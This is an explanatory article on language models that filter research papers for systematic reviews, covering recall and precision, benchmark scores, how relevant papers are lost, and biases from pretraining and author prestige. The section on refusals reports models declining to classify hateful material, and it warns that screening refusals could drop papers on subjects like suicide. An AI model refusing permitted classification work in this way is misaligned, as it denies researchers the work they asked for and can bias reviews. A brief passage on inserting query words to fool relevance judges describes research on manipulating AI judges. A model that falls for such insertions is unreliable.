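# Training bias in language models that filter research papers, and how feedback can correct it

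## How a language model filters research papers

A research filter is a large language model (a program trained on a vast body of text to produce text) that selects which papers reach a researcher. Most published tests of such filters come from systematic reviews, which try to find and assess every study that meets criteria the reviewers set in advance. Their searches are deliberately broad, so they return many papers, most of them usually irrelevant. For *SciLitBench*, a benchmark that grew out of one real review, Zabaleta and Lin (2026) retrieved 42,981 records, of which 1,819 passed screening, the step in which someone decides from the title and abstract alone whether a paper may meet the criteria. In *Has LLM Screening Performance Stalled in Software Engineering Systematic Reviews?*, Huotala, Kuutila and Mäntylä (2026) put the time a person takes to screen a paper at about 89 seconds.

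### One paper's route through the filter

A group at the University of Konstanz has published its filter, an open-source web application called LLMSurver, in unusual detail, including the wording of the prompt. Joos, Keim and Fischer (2025) describe it in *Leveraging LLMs for Semi-Automatic Corpus Filtration in Systematic Literature Reviews*. They ran it on the papers for their own review of "visual network analysis in immersive environments", meaning diagrams of nodes and links viewed in virtual reality or on comparable equipment. One of the papers they wanted covered graph visualisation on a large display wall and on mobile devices that track their own position.

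A paper like this enters through a keyword search. The group searched titles and abstracts in three computer science libraries: the ACM Digital Library, IEEE Xplore and Eurographics. "Network" is a poor keyword because it also matches papers on 5G, computer networks and neural networks, so the search returned many records. The researchers put the records into one format and removed duplicates and entries that were not papers, which left 8,323 papers.

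Some collections need another sorting step at this point because a record without an abstract gives the model almost no information. In *From Sentiment Classification to Actionable and Responsible Feedback* (2026), a review of research on how students evaluate teaching, 602 of 1,484 records had no abstract and were processed separately.

LLMSurver's prompt first gives the model the role of a computer science professor conducting a literature review and names the topic. It then specifies that papers must have both a network aspect and an immersive aspect, and gives examples of each, such as wall-sized displays for the immersive aspect. The model must discard papers that cover only one aspect, concern unrelated kinds of network, or leave it unclear whether network data is visualised. The paper's title and abstract follow, and the model must answer INCLUDE or DISCARD with a two-sentence reason.

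Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, returned DISCARD for the display-wall paper on the grounds that the paper "lacks explicit mention of immersive environments like virtual reality". But the prompt had listed wall-sized displays as an immersive environment. The model had extracted the right facts from the abstract but, in the researchers' view, applied the rules too strictly.

If the model had answered INCLUDE, a person would have read the abstract next and then perhaps the full text. Nobody reads a discarded paper unless it turns up later in the reference list of one that was kept. With any research filter, human readers therefore catch false inclusions (irrelevant papers kept) in the ordinary course of work but usually miss false exclusions (relevant papers discarded). LLMSurver reduces this problem by polling several models, but does not eliminate it.

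The model screens each abstract separately, with the same prompt, usually with no training for the particular review. *Using full agreement across multiple large language models for title-and-abstract screening* counts this as an advantage, because a human screener's standards can drift over weeks of work, while a model's earlier decisions don't influence its later ones. However, a mistaken tendency in a model applies to every paper, whereas a person's lapses from fatigue are more or less random. If the model had no training for the review, that tendency can only come from the prompt or from its earlier training.

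*TiAb Review Plugin* (2026) describes a browser tool whose prompt instructs the model to give a probability of inclusion between 0 and 1, rather than a yes or no, and to include when in doubt. A person then sets the threshold. In another design, the model judges each criterion separately and the software combines the answers by a fixed rule, for instance that a paper must meet every inclusion criterion and no exclusion criterion. Huotala and colleagues point out that one wrong judgement is then enough to exclude a relevant paper. If a model judged each of five criteria correctly 95% of the time, and its errors were independent, a filter using this rule would keep only about 77% of relevant papers.

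Language models are attractive for filtering papers because they are fast. In July 2024, OpenAI's commercial model GPT-4o could go through the whole Konstanz collection in under ten minutes for $28.81. A person working without a break would need about 69 hours at two papers a minute, a rate the group took from an earlier study, or about 206 hours at 89 seconds a paper.

### Filters in use

Reviewers in medicine already publish work that uses such filters. *Approaches in analyzing predictors of trial failure*, a review of research on why clinical trials fail, used Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet to discard papers whose titles were plainly off the subject and then sort the remaining abstracts into five levels of relevance. A human read the full abstracts in the top two levels and only the titles in the next two. The reviewers report that, in their validation, each step kept all the relevant papers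 and removed about 84% of the irrelevant ones.

Outside medicine, The Guardrail sorts new papers from arXiv, the public repository of preprints, by their relevance to AI safety. Each of its weekly digests from mid-January to the end of March 2026 presents ten papers from a pool of 664 to 1,352, so a reader who relies on the digest sees roughly one paper in a hundred. There is no list of correct answers to check the selection against, and making one would mean labelling hundreds of papers every week.

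A second AI safety project shows that the collection of papers can be biased before a model filters it. *i had claude read every ai safety paper since 2020* began with about 350 known papers, gathered some 8,000 that cited at least three of them, and had Claude read the roughly 3,000 that it confidently classed as AI safety. Work that cites other sources, or that appeared only as a blog post, had little chance of being in the 8,000, and correcting the model could not recover work that was missing from them.

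### Recall, precision and prevalence

The researchers judged 88 of the 8,323 papers in the Konstanz collection to be relevant, a prevalence (share of relevant papers) of 1.06%. The group scored every model against these human decisions, which are the reference labels. The labels can be wrong, as the researchers found when they checked their first pass and changed the labels of 34 papers.

Recall is the share of relevant papers that the filter keeps; medical researchers call it sensitivity. Precision is the share of kept papers that are relevant. Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash kept 67 of the 88 relevant papers, along with 91 irrelevant ones, so its recall was 67/88, or 76%, and its precision was 67/158, or 42%.

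Accuracy, the share of all decisions that are correct, is the more familiar measure, but it is nearly useless here because only about 1% of the papers are relevant. Gemini 1.5 Flash made the right decision on 98.65% of all the papers. A filter that discarded every paper would score higher, at 98.94%, because it would be right about all 8,235 irrelevant papers, but its recall would be zero.

Low prevalence also lowers precision, even in a careful filter. If a filter keeps all 88 relevant papers and wrongly keeps 1% of the others, it lets in 82 irrelevant papers and precision falls to 52%. The five medical reviews in *Artificial intelligence-driven study selection in systematic reviews of randomized controlled trials* ranged from 20 eligible studies among 3,966 to 70 among 485. In the review with 485 studies, the same 1% error would let in only four irrelevant papers, and precision would be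 about 95%. This makes precision hard to compare across reviews. Recall does not depend on prevalence in this way, and it is the number to look at first because nobody sees the papers a filter wrongly excludes.

### What single models scored

*Cutting Through the Clutter* (Joos, Keim and Fischer, 2024) reports the group's first results, which are now dated. Given the same prompt and the same papers, the small open model Llama-3 8B kept 860 papers and GPT-4o kept 130. Llama-3 8B found 86 of the 88 relevant papers but also kept 774 irrelevant ones. GPT-4o found 80 relevant papers and kept only 50 irrelevant ones. Claude 3.5 Sonnet found 76 relevant papers, and Gemini 1.5 Flash found the fewest, 67. Since the prompt and papers were the same, the gap between 860 and 130 must come from the models. It can't be attributed to any one stage of their training, however, because the models also differed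 in size and the two Llama models ran in compressed form. Joos and colleagues wrote that they could not easily say why Llama-3 8B leaned towards inclusion.

They repeated the exercise in autumn 2025 with thirteen newer models. The table shows the results Joos and colleagues report for eight of these models, with the do-nothing filter added for comparison.

| Filter | Relevant kept (of 88) | Irrelevant kept (of 8,235) | Recall | Precision | Accuracy |
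|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Scout | 86 | 341 | 97.7% | 20.1% | 95.88% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 85 | 134 | 96.6% | 38.8% | 98.35% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 85 | 140 | 96.6% | 37.8% | 98.28% |
| GPT-5 | 80 | 58 | 90.9% | 58.0% | 99.21% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 79 | 68 | 89.8% | 53.7% | 99.07% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 77 | 39 | 87.5% | 66.4% | 99.40% |
| Qwen3 235B | 72 | 30 | 81.8% | 70.6% | 99.45% |
| Qwen3 8B | 56 | 33 | 63.6% | 62.9% | 99.22% |
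| Discard everything | 0 | 0 | 0% | undefined | 98.94% |

Qwen3 8B, a small model from Alibaba, made one more correct decision than GPT-5 over the whole collection, but it missed 32 relevant papers while GPT-5 missed 8. The large Qwen3, the most accurate model in the table, missed 16. Among the leading commercial models, recall improved little in a year, except for Gemini, which went from keeping 67 relevant papers to keeping 79. GPT-5 kept as many relevant papers as GPT-4o, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept one more than its predecessor, with far fewer false inclusions.

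These results cover one topic, and recall was much lower in wider tests. On a sample of 1,726 papers from 24 software engineering reviews, Huotala and colleagues found a recall of 0.41 for GPT-5.5, 0.38 for Claude Opus 4.7 and 0.39 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Seven older models averaged 0.51 on the same sample. Recall depended more on the review than on the model. On the full collection of 34,528 papers, the nine models that the researchers ran missed between 18% and 85% of the relevant papers, depending on the review. Some of these misses have little to do with the models, since reviewers may apply criteria, such as year or venue of publication, that rarely appear in an abstract. Even so, a model's 90% recall on the Konstanz papers does not predict its recall on another subject.

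### The training behind the decision

A model that returns INCLUDE or DISCARD has been through several kinds of training, none of which normally had screening as its purpose.

Pretraining comes first and gives the model most of its abilities. Developers train the model on an enormous quantity of text, including web pages, books, computer code and scientific articles, to predict each next fragment from the ones before it. Nobody labels the text for truth or relevance. The model learns about research as a by-product of prediction, including which terms belong to which field and how the report of a clinical trial usually reads, and subjects that appear often in the text contribute more to what it learns. A model that has only been pretrained makes a poor filter, because it might well continue LLMSurver's prompt with another abstract instead of a decision.

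In instruction tuning, developers train the model further on instructions paired with good responses, until it can roughly follow new instructions. A filter depends on this stage to follow the criteria and to give its output in the right form, but the training doesn't guarantee either. In the autumn 2025 test, an 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek R1 gave incomplete or irrelevant replies for 34 papers. The researchers counted those papers as included, to be on the safe side.

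Preference training then pushes the model towards answers that people, or models standing in for them, prefer. Its best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare alternative answers to the same request, a second model learns to predict their choices, and the developers adjust the language model so that the second model scores its answers highly. These people usually rate the replies of a general assistant. They may reward a reply for being helpful, harmless or confident in tone, but they don't judge whether a paper belongs in a review, so any effect of preference training on screening decisions is a side effect.

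### A claim about bias

In a 2024 discussion of their method's limits, Joos and colleagues wrote that language models may carry biases from the data, training or RLHF, and that these can lead to "biased or incomplete results". They called it crucial to address such biases and suggested using interactive feedback loops and visual analytics. In such a feedback loop, people's corrections change the filter's later decisions.

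The claim is plausible, but the paper does not test it. In support, the group cited 2022 work by Yuntao Bai and colleagues on training an assistant with RLHF, which did not study screening. The group's own experiment compared five finished models on one collection. It did not compare a model before and after a stage of training, so it could not have shown which stage, if any, caused a model to miss a paper.

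"Bias" is also ambiguous here. It may mean that a model keeps too many or too few papers overall, which is called prediction bias. Llama-3 8B, for example, kept 860 papers when only 88 were relevant. It may also mean that a model keeps about the right number of papers but picks the wrong ones. Qwen3 8B kept 89 papers, almost exactly the true number, but 33 of them were irrelevant. We can't tell from the counts alone whether those errors follow a pattern, such as by subject or writing style.

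The 2025 paper does not repeat the remark about RLHF, but it describes a feedback loop in which researchers read the model's reasons and rewrite the prompt. In an experiment with seven rewritten prompts, Llama 3.1 8B lost fewer relevant papers. Better instructions can evidently recover papers, but because the model's training did not change, the experiment doesn't show whether training caused the losses.

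## How relevant papers go missing

A research filter can lose a relevant paper even when the model never judges it irrelevant. For example, the software may be unable to use the model's answer, or the paper's record may lack the abstract the model needs to decide. These failures need different fixes, but the researcher can't tell them apart because in each case the paper never appears.

### Wrong judgements

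Relevant papers are lost most obviously when the model gives a clear but wrong DISCARD. Joos and colleagues read the reasons Llama 3.1 8B gave for discarding 16 relevant papers. One of these papers used virtual reality to explore genomic data. The model identified that the paper drew gene expression networks as node-link diagrams, which the reviewers were looking for, but discarded it because network visualisation was not "its primary focus". In many of the other cases, the model similarly identified both the network and the immersive display, then rejected the application as too specialised.

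An error of this kind has the right format and a plausible reason, so nobody can tell it from a correct decision without reading the abstract. Errors are easier to notice when a model discards nearly everything. *Beyond Accuracy* (Hida, Ribeiro and Yahata, 2026) tested twelve models on two reviews, one of them about game-based learning. On that review, Llama 4 Scout discarded almost every paper, although about a third were relevant. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.04, which implies a recall of roughly 2%. Its accuracy was still 68%, but counting the papers it kept would have revealed the problem immediately.

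### Unusable answers and refusals

The software has to turn each of the model's replies into a decision, and someone must choose what happens to the paper when it can't. When this happened with 34 papers in LLMSurver, the researchers kept them. In *Compact large language models for title and abstract screening in systematic reviews*, Sciurti, Migliara and colleagues (2025) asked three small models to rate each record from 0 to 100 and scored any invalid reply as zero. Zero was below every cut-off they used, so this excluded the paper.

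Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B gave invalid replies for 0.1% to 0.3% of records, and GPT-4o mini gave none. In the largest of the three reviews, with 21,116 records, those rates would affect 21 to 63 papers. Human screeners had passed only 1.5% of that collection, so discarding those papers would probably have lost at most one relevant paper, if the invalid replies occurred at random. A person could have screened all 63 in about an hour and a half, at 89 seconds a paper.

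Refusals are less likely to be random. Developers train models to decline some requests on sensitive subjects, and a model may refuse because of words in an abstract even though its task is only to classify the paper. No published study appears to have measured refusals in paper screening. The nearest evidence comes from experiments in which models label hateful material. In *More Than Sum of Its Parts* (2026), most models refused a negligible number of items, but GPT-5 refused many. Recasting the task so that the model acted as a judge ruling on the material reduced the refusals to 77, or 6.54% of the items. In *Is GPT-4o mini Blinded by its Own Safety Filters?* (2025), that model refused 144 items in a test on hateful memes. Abstracts are much drier than memes, so these numbers may not apply to screening.

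As with malformed replies, the effect of a refusal depends on how the software handles it. The researchers in the GPT-4o mini test counted every refusal as a hateful item, on the assumption that hateful content had triggered it. A filter that treated refusals this way would keep the paper. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026), where models edited social media posts, removed refusals from its analysis, using a second model to find them because it worked better than matching keywords. Removal makes sense in an experiment on editing, but in a filter it would exclude the paper. A review of sexual violence or suicide, for example, could lose the papers that describe its subject most explicitly.

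### Missing abstracts

In the three reviews that Sciurti and colleagues used, between 7.3% and 14.3% of records had no abstract, and the models rated those papers on the title alone. Hida and colleagues measured the effect of a missing abstract by giving models different parts of the same 100 records. The abstract alone worked as well as the abstract with the title and keywords. Removing the abstract and keeping only the title and keywords lowered accuracy by 5.55 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.16 to 9.94).

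A fall in accuracy could come from discarding relevant papers or from keeping irrelevant ones. *Prompt engineering of large language models for paper screening in medical meta-analyses* (Adam, Abosabie and colleagues, 2026) reported the two errors separately. Three open models screened papers for four medical reviews, once from titles and once from abstracts. Mean recall, the share of relevant papers kept, was 80.5% with titles and 86.6% with abstracts. The models discarded 46.3% of the irrelevant papers with titles and 30.9% with abstracts. They therefore discarded more papers of both kinds when they had less information, although keeping more would have been safer.

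This loss is easy to prevent, since the software can list the records without abstracts before screening starts and a person can look them up. Published tests often avoid the problem by leaving out incomplete records, so their recall figures describe the more complete part of a collection. Hida and colleagues dropped 56 of the 448 candidates in one review because of duplication, missing abstracts or inconsistent details. *Artificial intelligence-driven study selection in systematic reviews of randomized controlled trials* excluded every study whose full text could not be obtained, which in one review meant 115 of 485.

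### Different answers on repeated runs

A setting called temperature controls how much chance affects a language model's choice of each fragment of its reply. At a temperature of zero, the model should always choose the most likely fragment and so give the same reply each time it gets the same input. In practice its replies may still vary, because of rounding in the calculations and the way the hardware runs them in parallel. Hida and colleagues ran each of their twelve models five times at a temperature of zero. Agreement between runs ranged from 0.55 for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 1.0 for Llama 3.3 70B, on a scale where 1 means perfect agreement.

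*Optimal large language models to screen citations for systematic reviews* (Oami, Okada and Nakada, 2025) found much steadier behaviour. It tested four models on five clinical questions from the Japanese guidelines on sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Across three runs, the models gave the same answer for 95.9% to 98.9% of records. But only 41 of the 16,669 records were ultimately relevant, so a model could have changed its answer on every one of them and still reached 99.75% agreement. Overall agreement, like accuracy, therefore mostly reflects how a model handles irrelevant papers. The paper does report few discrepancies among the studies that the guideline reviewers finally included.

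In the study of five medical reviews, Gemini 2.0 Flash read the full texts for one review three times and found between 25 and 27 of the 30 eligible studies. Reviewers could therefore miss two more studies with one run than with another. Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 gave identical answers every time, because the researchers ran them on their own computer and fixed the seed, the number that determines the models' random choices.

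A model can give the same wrong answer every time. On the smaller of Hida and colleagues' two reviews, Claude 3 Haiku and Llama 3.2 3B both had 61.1% accuracy in all five runs, the same as a filter that discarded every paper would have had. Running a model again may recover a paper lost by chance, but not one that the model always discards.

### Several papers in one prompt

Putting several papers in one prompt is cheaper than judging them one at a time because the software sends the instructions only once. However, the earlier papers can affect how the model judges the later ones. Psychologists call this kind of influence priming, and it also occurs in human assessors.

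In *AI Can Be Cognitively Biased*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024) tested four models for priming, using short passages that people had already graded from 0 to 3 for relevance to a search query. In each trial, they showed the model four or eight grade 2 passages twice, once after a run of grade 3 passages and once after a run of grade 0 passages, and asked it to score the whole batch each time. A model affected by priming would score the same grade 2 passages differently in the two batches. They repeated this 20 times for each of ten queries.

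GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 13B gave the grade 2 passages lower scores after highly relevant ones at every batch size. Llama 2 70B did so only in the smallest batches, with four passages before and four after. With eight before and eight after, it scored them slightly higher.

Priming would make a filter more likely to discard a borderline paper that comes after strong ones. Where only 1% of a collection is relevant, most papers follow irrelevant ones, so priming should mainly raise scores and cause false inclusions. The risk of false exclusions is greater if the database sorts its results by relevance, because the strong and borderline papers are then together at the top. Adam and colleagues shuffled their papers before every run, which keeps priming from lowering the same papers' scores each time but doesn't remove the effect.

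The models in this experiment are old and the passages were not abstracts, so the effect could be larger or smaller in a current filter. In a follow-up on 49 queries, Chen, Fang and colleagues (2025) tried to reduce priming by telling models to imitate a personality. Telling them to be highly open to new ideas reduced priming in all eight set-ups for Llama 3 70B, but in only two of eight for GPT-3.5. They did not test whether the judgements became more accurate. Giving the model one paper at a time avoids priming.

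### Measured recall

Most tests report a single recall figure that includes losses from all these routes. Wang, Qasem and colleagues (2026) ran one of the most recent tests for their review, *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning for Emergency Department Overcrowding*. They screened 1,888 records with two Llama models on their own hardware, then checked the models against human decisions on 150 of the records. The table compares their result with four others.

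| Study | Models | Relevant papers in the test | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oami and colleagues | Four large models | 41 of 16,669, five sepsis questions | 85% to 94%, pooled |
| Sciurti and colleagues | Three small models | 322 of 21,116, largest of three reviews | 74.5% to 99.7%, at a cut-off of 50 |
| Adam and colleagues | Three open models, 515 prompts | 61 of 702, four medical reviews | 83.6% on average |
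| *Artificial intelligence-driven study selection in systematic reviews of randomized controlled trials* | Three models | 181 of 10,819, five medical reviews | 76.7% to 100% |
| Wang and colleagues | Two local Llama models | 80 of 150, one review | 67.5% and 80% |

In the sepsis test, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept all 41 relevant papers. Their pooled recall was 94% rather than 100%, apparently because the method for combining five small samples lowers perfect scores. GPT-4o kept 37 of the 41 (90%), and its pooled recall was 85%.

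The result from Wang and colleagues is the lowest in the table and the hardest to interpret. In a sample of 150 records, 80 of which (53%) were relevant, Llama 3.3 70B missed 26 relevant papers and Llama 4 Scout missed 16. Wang and colleagues describe the sample as random, but their full procedure, in which people settled disagreements between the models, passed only 390 of the 1,888 records (21%). If 53% of the whole collection was relevant, the procedure lost more than 600 relevant papers. If not, the sample is unrepresentative, and the recall measured on it may not apply to the full review.

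Human screeners miss papers too. Adam and colleagues cite a 2020 trial in which 280 people screened 2,000 abstracts. A single screener caught 86.6% of the relevant papers on average, and a pair caught 97.5%. Many of the models in the table do about as well as a single screener by this measure, though the collections differed.

### Why the results vary so much

Llama 4 Scout's recall was 97.7% on the Konstanz papers, 80% on the emergency department sample and about 2% on the papers about game-based learning. These tests differed in their instructions as well as their papers.

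Adam and colleagues isolated the effect of the instructions by testing 515 prompts on three models and four reviews, screening titles and abstracts separately, for a total of 12,360 runs. Averaged over models, reviews and screening stages, recall ranged from 35.6% for the worst prompt to 98.8% for the best. The best prompt was "You are a world-class clinical researcher", followed only by instructions on the format of the answer. It achieved this recall by keeping almost every paper, including all but 8.7% of the irrelevant ones. Prompts that listed the review's criteria had lower recall than prompts with no information about the review (79.9% against 84.5%), but discarded almost twice as many irrelevant papers. Two studies can therefore report different recall because one group was willing to read more irrelevant papers than the other.

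Measured recall also depends on which papers count as relevant. Oami and colleagues scored each model against two sets of papers. GPT-4o's pooled recall was 85% for the 41 papers that human reviewers accepted after reading the full text, but 75% for the 252 they had accepted based on title and abstract. The reviewers later rejected most of those 252, so some of the model's apparent misses were papers the review did not need.

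Recall is a noisy measure when there are few relevant papers. One of the sepsis questions had only four, and GPT-4o missed one, which lowered its recall on that question by 25 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval for GPT-4o's pooled recall runs from 67% to 94%. In a test of this size, a gap of a few points between two models is weak evidence that one is better.

Some subjects are easier to screen than others. Sciurti and colleagues had their best results on a review of vitamins and COVID-19. They suggest this was because the review required randomised trials, whose abstracts tend to follow a standard structure. Recall was low in Huotala and colleagues' software engineering reviews, perhaps partly because the reviews used criteria that abstracts rarely mention.

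### Why it matters which papers are missing

Two filters with the same recall can lead a researcher to different conclusions. Suppose that a review should contain twenty trials of a treatment. Ten found an effect of 0.4 and ten found an effect of 0.1, so the mean is 0.25 if every trial counts equally. (A real meta-analysis, which combines the results of several studies into one estimate, would usually give some trials more weight.) A filter keeps 95% of the first group and 70% of the second. On average it passes on 9.5 trials from the first and 7 from the second, and the mean becomes

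(9.5 × 0.4 + 7 × 0.1) / 16.5 ≈ 0.27.

The filter's recall is 82.5%. Another filter with the same recall that lost trials at random would leave the mean at 0.25 on average.

The shift in the mean equals the covariance between a trial's chance of being kept and its effect, divided by the recall. Here that is 0.01875 / 0.825, or about 0.023. If the chance of being kept is unrelated to the effect, the covariance is zero and the mean does not shift on average, however low the recall. A filter that lost 40% of trials at random would therefore give a less biased but less precise answer than this one, which loses 17.5%.

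Random losses can still distort the result of a single review. In the example, they would typically move the mean by about 0.016 in either direction, not much less than the systematic shift of 0.023. But the random error shrinks as the number of trials grows. With 200 trials it would be about 0.005, while the systematic shift would stay the same. Selective losses therefore matter most, compared with chance, in large reviews, where a filter also saves the most work.

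A real filter could easily produce such a pattern. For example, a trial that found no effect on an outcome may not mention that outcome in its abstract, and a filter that requires the outcome to appear there would discard the trial. Selective losses can also distort a review that doesn't calculate an average. Llama 3.1 8B tended to discard papers whose applications it treated as too specialised, so a survey of the papers it kept would make the field look less applied than it is.

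The five studies in the table measured how many papers the models missed, but not how those losses would change a meta-analysis's pooled result. In the five medical reviews, Qwen 2.5 missed 33 of the 181 eligible studies, and we can't tell from its recall whether those 33 had different findings from the rest. The direct test would be to take a finished meta-analysis, remove the trials that a filter discarded and recalculate the result.

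## What pretraining data does to judgements of relevance

Pretraining could make a filter miss some kinds of relevant papers more than others, because a model learns much less about rare terms than about common ones. After each prediction, the training procedure slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the correct text fragment more likely next time. A term that occurs in only ten documents affects very few of these adjustments compared with one that occurs in a million.

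When the model screens an abstract, it calculates a probability for each possible answer. These probabilities depend partly on how strongly the model links the words in the abstract to the criteria in the prompt. Suppose an abstract uses a rare term for something the reviewers want, and the model links that term to the criteria weakly enough to halve the odds of INCLUDE. A clear case that would have had a 99% chance of inclusion falls only to 98%. A borderline paper falls from 60% to 43%, so a filter that takes the more likely answer discards it. Gaps in the model's knowledge should therefore mostly affect borderline papers.

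The effect also depends on the task. When a researcher asks a model to name papers on a subject from memory, it can only offer papers it remembers, which favours famous ones. If the researcher instead supplies an abstract and asks whether it fits the subject, the model can judge a paper that wasn't in its training data. Screening is the second kind of task, but some of the best-known evidence of bias comes from the first.

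### Unfamiliar terms and languages

Specialist terms cause trouble when they are rare or when they have a more common meaning elsewhere. A review of virtual reality might want papers on the CAVE, a room with images projected on its walls, but in most text a cave is a hole in the rock. In *Highlighting Case Studies in LLM Literature Review of Interdisciplinary System Science*, McGinness, Baumgartner and colleagues (2024) expected this problem with research on food systems and crisis response, where ordinary words have narrow technical meanings. They put experts' definitions into the prompts for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They varied the model and how they divided up the task, but not the definitions, so it is unclear how much the definitions helped.

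A term newer than the training text is an extreme case. The World Health Organization adopted the name "mpox" for monkeypox in November 2022. The training text of Llama 3 8B, one of the models that Adam and colleagues tested, ended in March 2023, so it can include only a few months of papers that used the new name. An abstract often gives enough clues, such as the symptoms or the name of the virus, to work out a new term. When it doesn't, a model might fail to match "mpox" to a criterion that mentions only monkeypox. The risk is greatest for filters that sort the latest papers.

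Models' errors do cluster by subject, at least when they judge web passages. Mohtadi and Demartini (2026), in *Query-Document Dense Vectors for LLM Relevance Judgment Bias Analysis*, grouped about 20,000 pairs of queries and passages by similarity of meaning, then compared the labels from people and four models within each group. Disagreement was concentrated in certain groups, most often where the query asked for a definition, concerned policy or was ambiguous. However, GPT-4o departed further from the human labels in dense groups of similar pairs than on isolated pairs, so unusual material was not the main source of trouble. (A pair that was unusual in this collection may still have been on a subject common in the training text.)

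Most pretraining text is in English, which could disadvantage papers written in other languages and papers about places or languages that English text rarely covers. *The role of large language models in the peer-review process* argues that models trained mainly on English papers from leading institutions may favour dominant academic perspectives, but does not measure this effect. The four reviews that Adam and colleagues used, and all the studies those reviews included, were in English. No published screening experiment appears to have tested whether translating an abstract changes a model's verdict.

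*Are Non-English Papers Reviewed Fairly?* (2026) found evidence that human reviewers of language-processing research penalise papers for the languages they study. The rate of this bias was 4.18% for papers that named several languages and about 0.3% for papers not about any particular language. A model trained on reviews like these might learn the same bias, but the study did not test this.

### Shared words in place of shared meaning

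Two passages that share many words are usually about the same thing, so a model trained to predict text can learn to treat shared words as a clue. It may rely on them too much. *LLMs can be Fooled into Labelling a Document as Relevant* (2025) found that inserting the words of a search query into random passages, and into passages that both people and the model had judged irrelevant, often made models label them relevant. *Research reveals potential bias in Large Language Models' text relevance assessments* (2025), a summary by the researchers' institute, the ADM+S Centre, reports that the models' "non-relevant" labels were generally reliable.

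A later experiment, *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (2026), tested the effect of a query's words separately from its meaning by adding one sentence to the start of irrelevant passages. Relevance scores rose when the sentence contained all the query's main words but was unrelated to its meaning. When the sentence was the query itself, Google's Gemma gave most of the irrelevant passages the highest possible score, while Mistral and Qwen models were relatively robust. All these models were pretrained on huge collections of text, so the weakness is evidently not an inevitable result of pretraining.

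The same error occurs in screening. In *Understanding LLMs in Title-Abstract Screening* (2026), a model included a paper on managing type 1 diabetes because the paper mentioned open-source software for delivering insulin, although it was clearly outside the review's scope. In another review, a model included a paper on testing hardware, a topic the criteria explicitly excluded.

Reliance on keywords could also cause false exclusions when an abstract describes the right subject in different words from the prompt. The study found no clear case of this, but the keyword search may already have missed papers that avoid the usual words. Gemini did exclude a relevant paper that had plenty of the right words. The paper covered the use of language models for software testing, code generation and bug fixing, and Gemini excluded it because testing was not its sole focus. Llama 3.1 8B made the same kind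 of mistake on the Konstanz papers.

### Naming papers from memory

A model that names papers from memory is more likely to name those that other writers mention often, because each mention gives it another chance to learn the title. In *Large Language Models Reflect Human Citation Patterns with a Heightened Citation Bias*, Algaba, Mazijn and colleagues (2025) took 166 machine learning papers, hid what each citation referred to, and asked GPT-4 to suggest suitable references. About 64% of its suggestions were real papers. These real papers had a median citation count 1,326 higher than the references the 166 papers actually cited. The gap remained after the researchers allowed for year, venue, title length and number of authors.

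In a larger test across many fields, Algaba, Holst and colleagues (*How Deep Do Large Language Models Internalize Scientific Literature and Citation Practices?*, 2025) gave GPT-4o the details and abstracts of 10,000 papers and asked for as many references as each paper had, 274,951 in total. Fewer than half of the suggestions matched a real paper. Of those that did, about 90% were among the most cited 10% of papers in their field and year. Over 60% were in the top 1%, more than twice the share among the papers' actual references.

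A more recent study, *Citing Less Critically* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), had six models write replacements for the citation sentences in 1,746 papers on language processing. Taken together, the models also over-cited popular work. The evidence on papers' age is less consistent. These models favoured older papers, whereas GPT-4o's suggestions in the 10,000-paper test were more recent than the actual references, mainly because of the references it made up.

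We can learn little about screening from these studies. In a screening task the database search has already found the paper, and the model normally doesn't see how often others have cited it. Algaba, Holst and colleagues themselves distinguish between models that suggest papers from memory and tools that search a database, and they expect the tools to behave more like existing academic search engines.

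Fame could still affect a verdict if the model recognised the paper. In *Prestige over merit*, Howell, Wang and colleagues (2025) removed the authors' names from ten papers in *PNAS*, a leading scientific journal. GPT-4o mini could still identify who wrote six of them. The journal had published them after the model's training text ended, but earlier versions and press coverage had put the titles and names into that text. The model stopped recognising the papers only after the researchers altered the titles and abstracts. Models probably recognise ordinary papers less often. Comparing a filter's recall on much-cited and little-cited relevant papers of the same age and subject would test directly whether fame affects its verdicts.

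### Famous names and institutions

A filter that sees authors' names may favour a famous author even when it doesn't recognise the paper. In *Unequal Scientific Recognition in the Age of LLMs*, Liu, Elekes and colleagues tested whether models recognised 100,000 physicists, and found that recognition rose with citations and differed by gender and region. Researchers have tested whether such recognition affects judgements by changing only the names or institutions attached to papers.

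Howell and colleagues gave their ten altered papers invented authors from Harvard, Stanford or one of two little-known public universities nearby. GPT-4o mini assessed each paper many times, both as a journal editor and as a reviewer. Papers credited to the less prestigious universities scored 1.0% lower when the model acted as editor and 0.6% lower when it acted as reviewer. As reviewer, it recommended rejecting 7.2% of them, compared with 6.7% of the papers credited to Harvard or Stanford. The task closest to screening was deciding, as editor, whether to reject a paper without review. The rejection rate there differed by only 0.02 percentage points, which chance could explain. Gender and race had smaller average effects on scores than prestige did, at 0.3% or less. Because *PNAS* had already accepted all ten papers, few were close to being rejected, and prestige could matter more for weaker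 papers.

*Justice in Judgment* (Macharla Vasu, Sheth and colleagues, 2025) included weaker papers. Nine models rated each of 252 submissions to ICLR, a machine learning conference, from 1 to 10 with different universities attached. ICLR had accepted half of the submissions. The table gives five of the models' results for the accepted papers.

| Model | Higher rating with stronger university | Higher rating with weaker university | Same rating |
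|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite | 25.2% | 7.4% | 67.4% |
| QwQ 32B | 22.7% | 9.8% | 67.5% |
| GPT-4o mini | 15.3% | 6.2% | 78.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.5% | 2.0% | 95.5% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 1.7% | 1.1% | 97.2% |

All nine models favoured the stronger universities, but the university usually made no difference. If every difference for GPT-4o mini was a single point, the average gap was only 0.09 points, similar to the effect Howell and colleagues found. The effect on decisions can be larger. QwQ 32B moved 7.9% of accepted papers below the acceptance threshold when they came from a weaker university, and 3.2% when they came from a stronger one.

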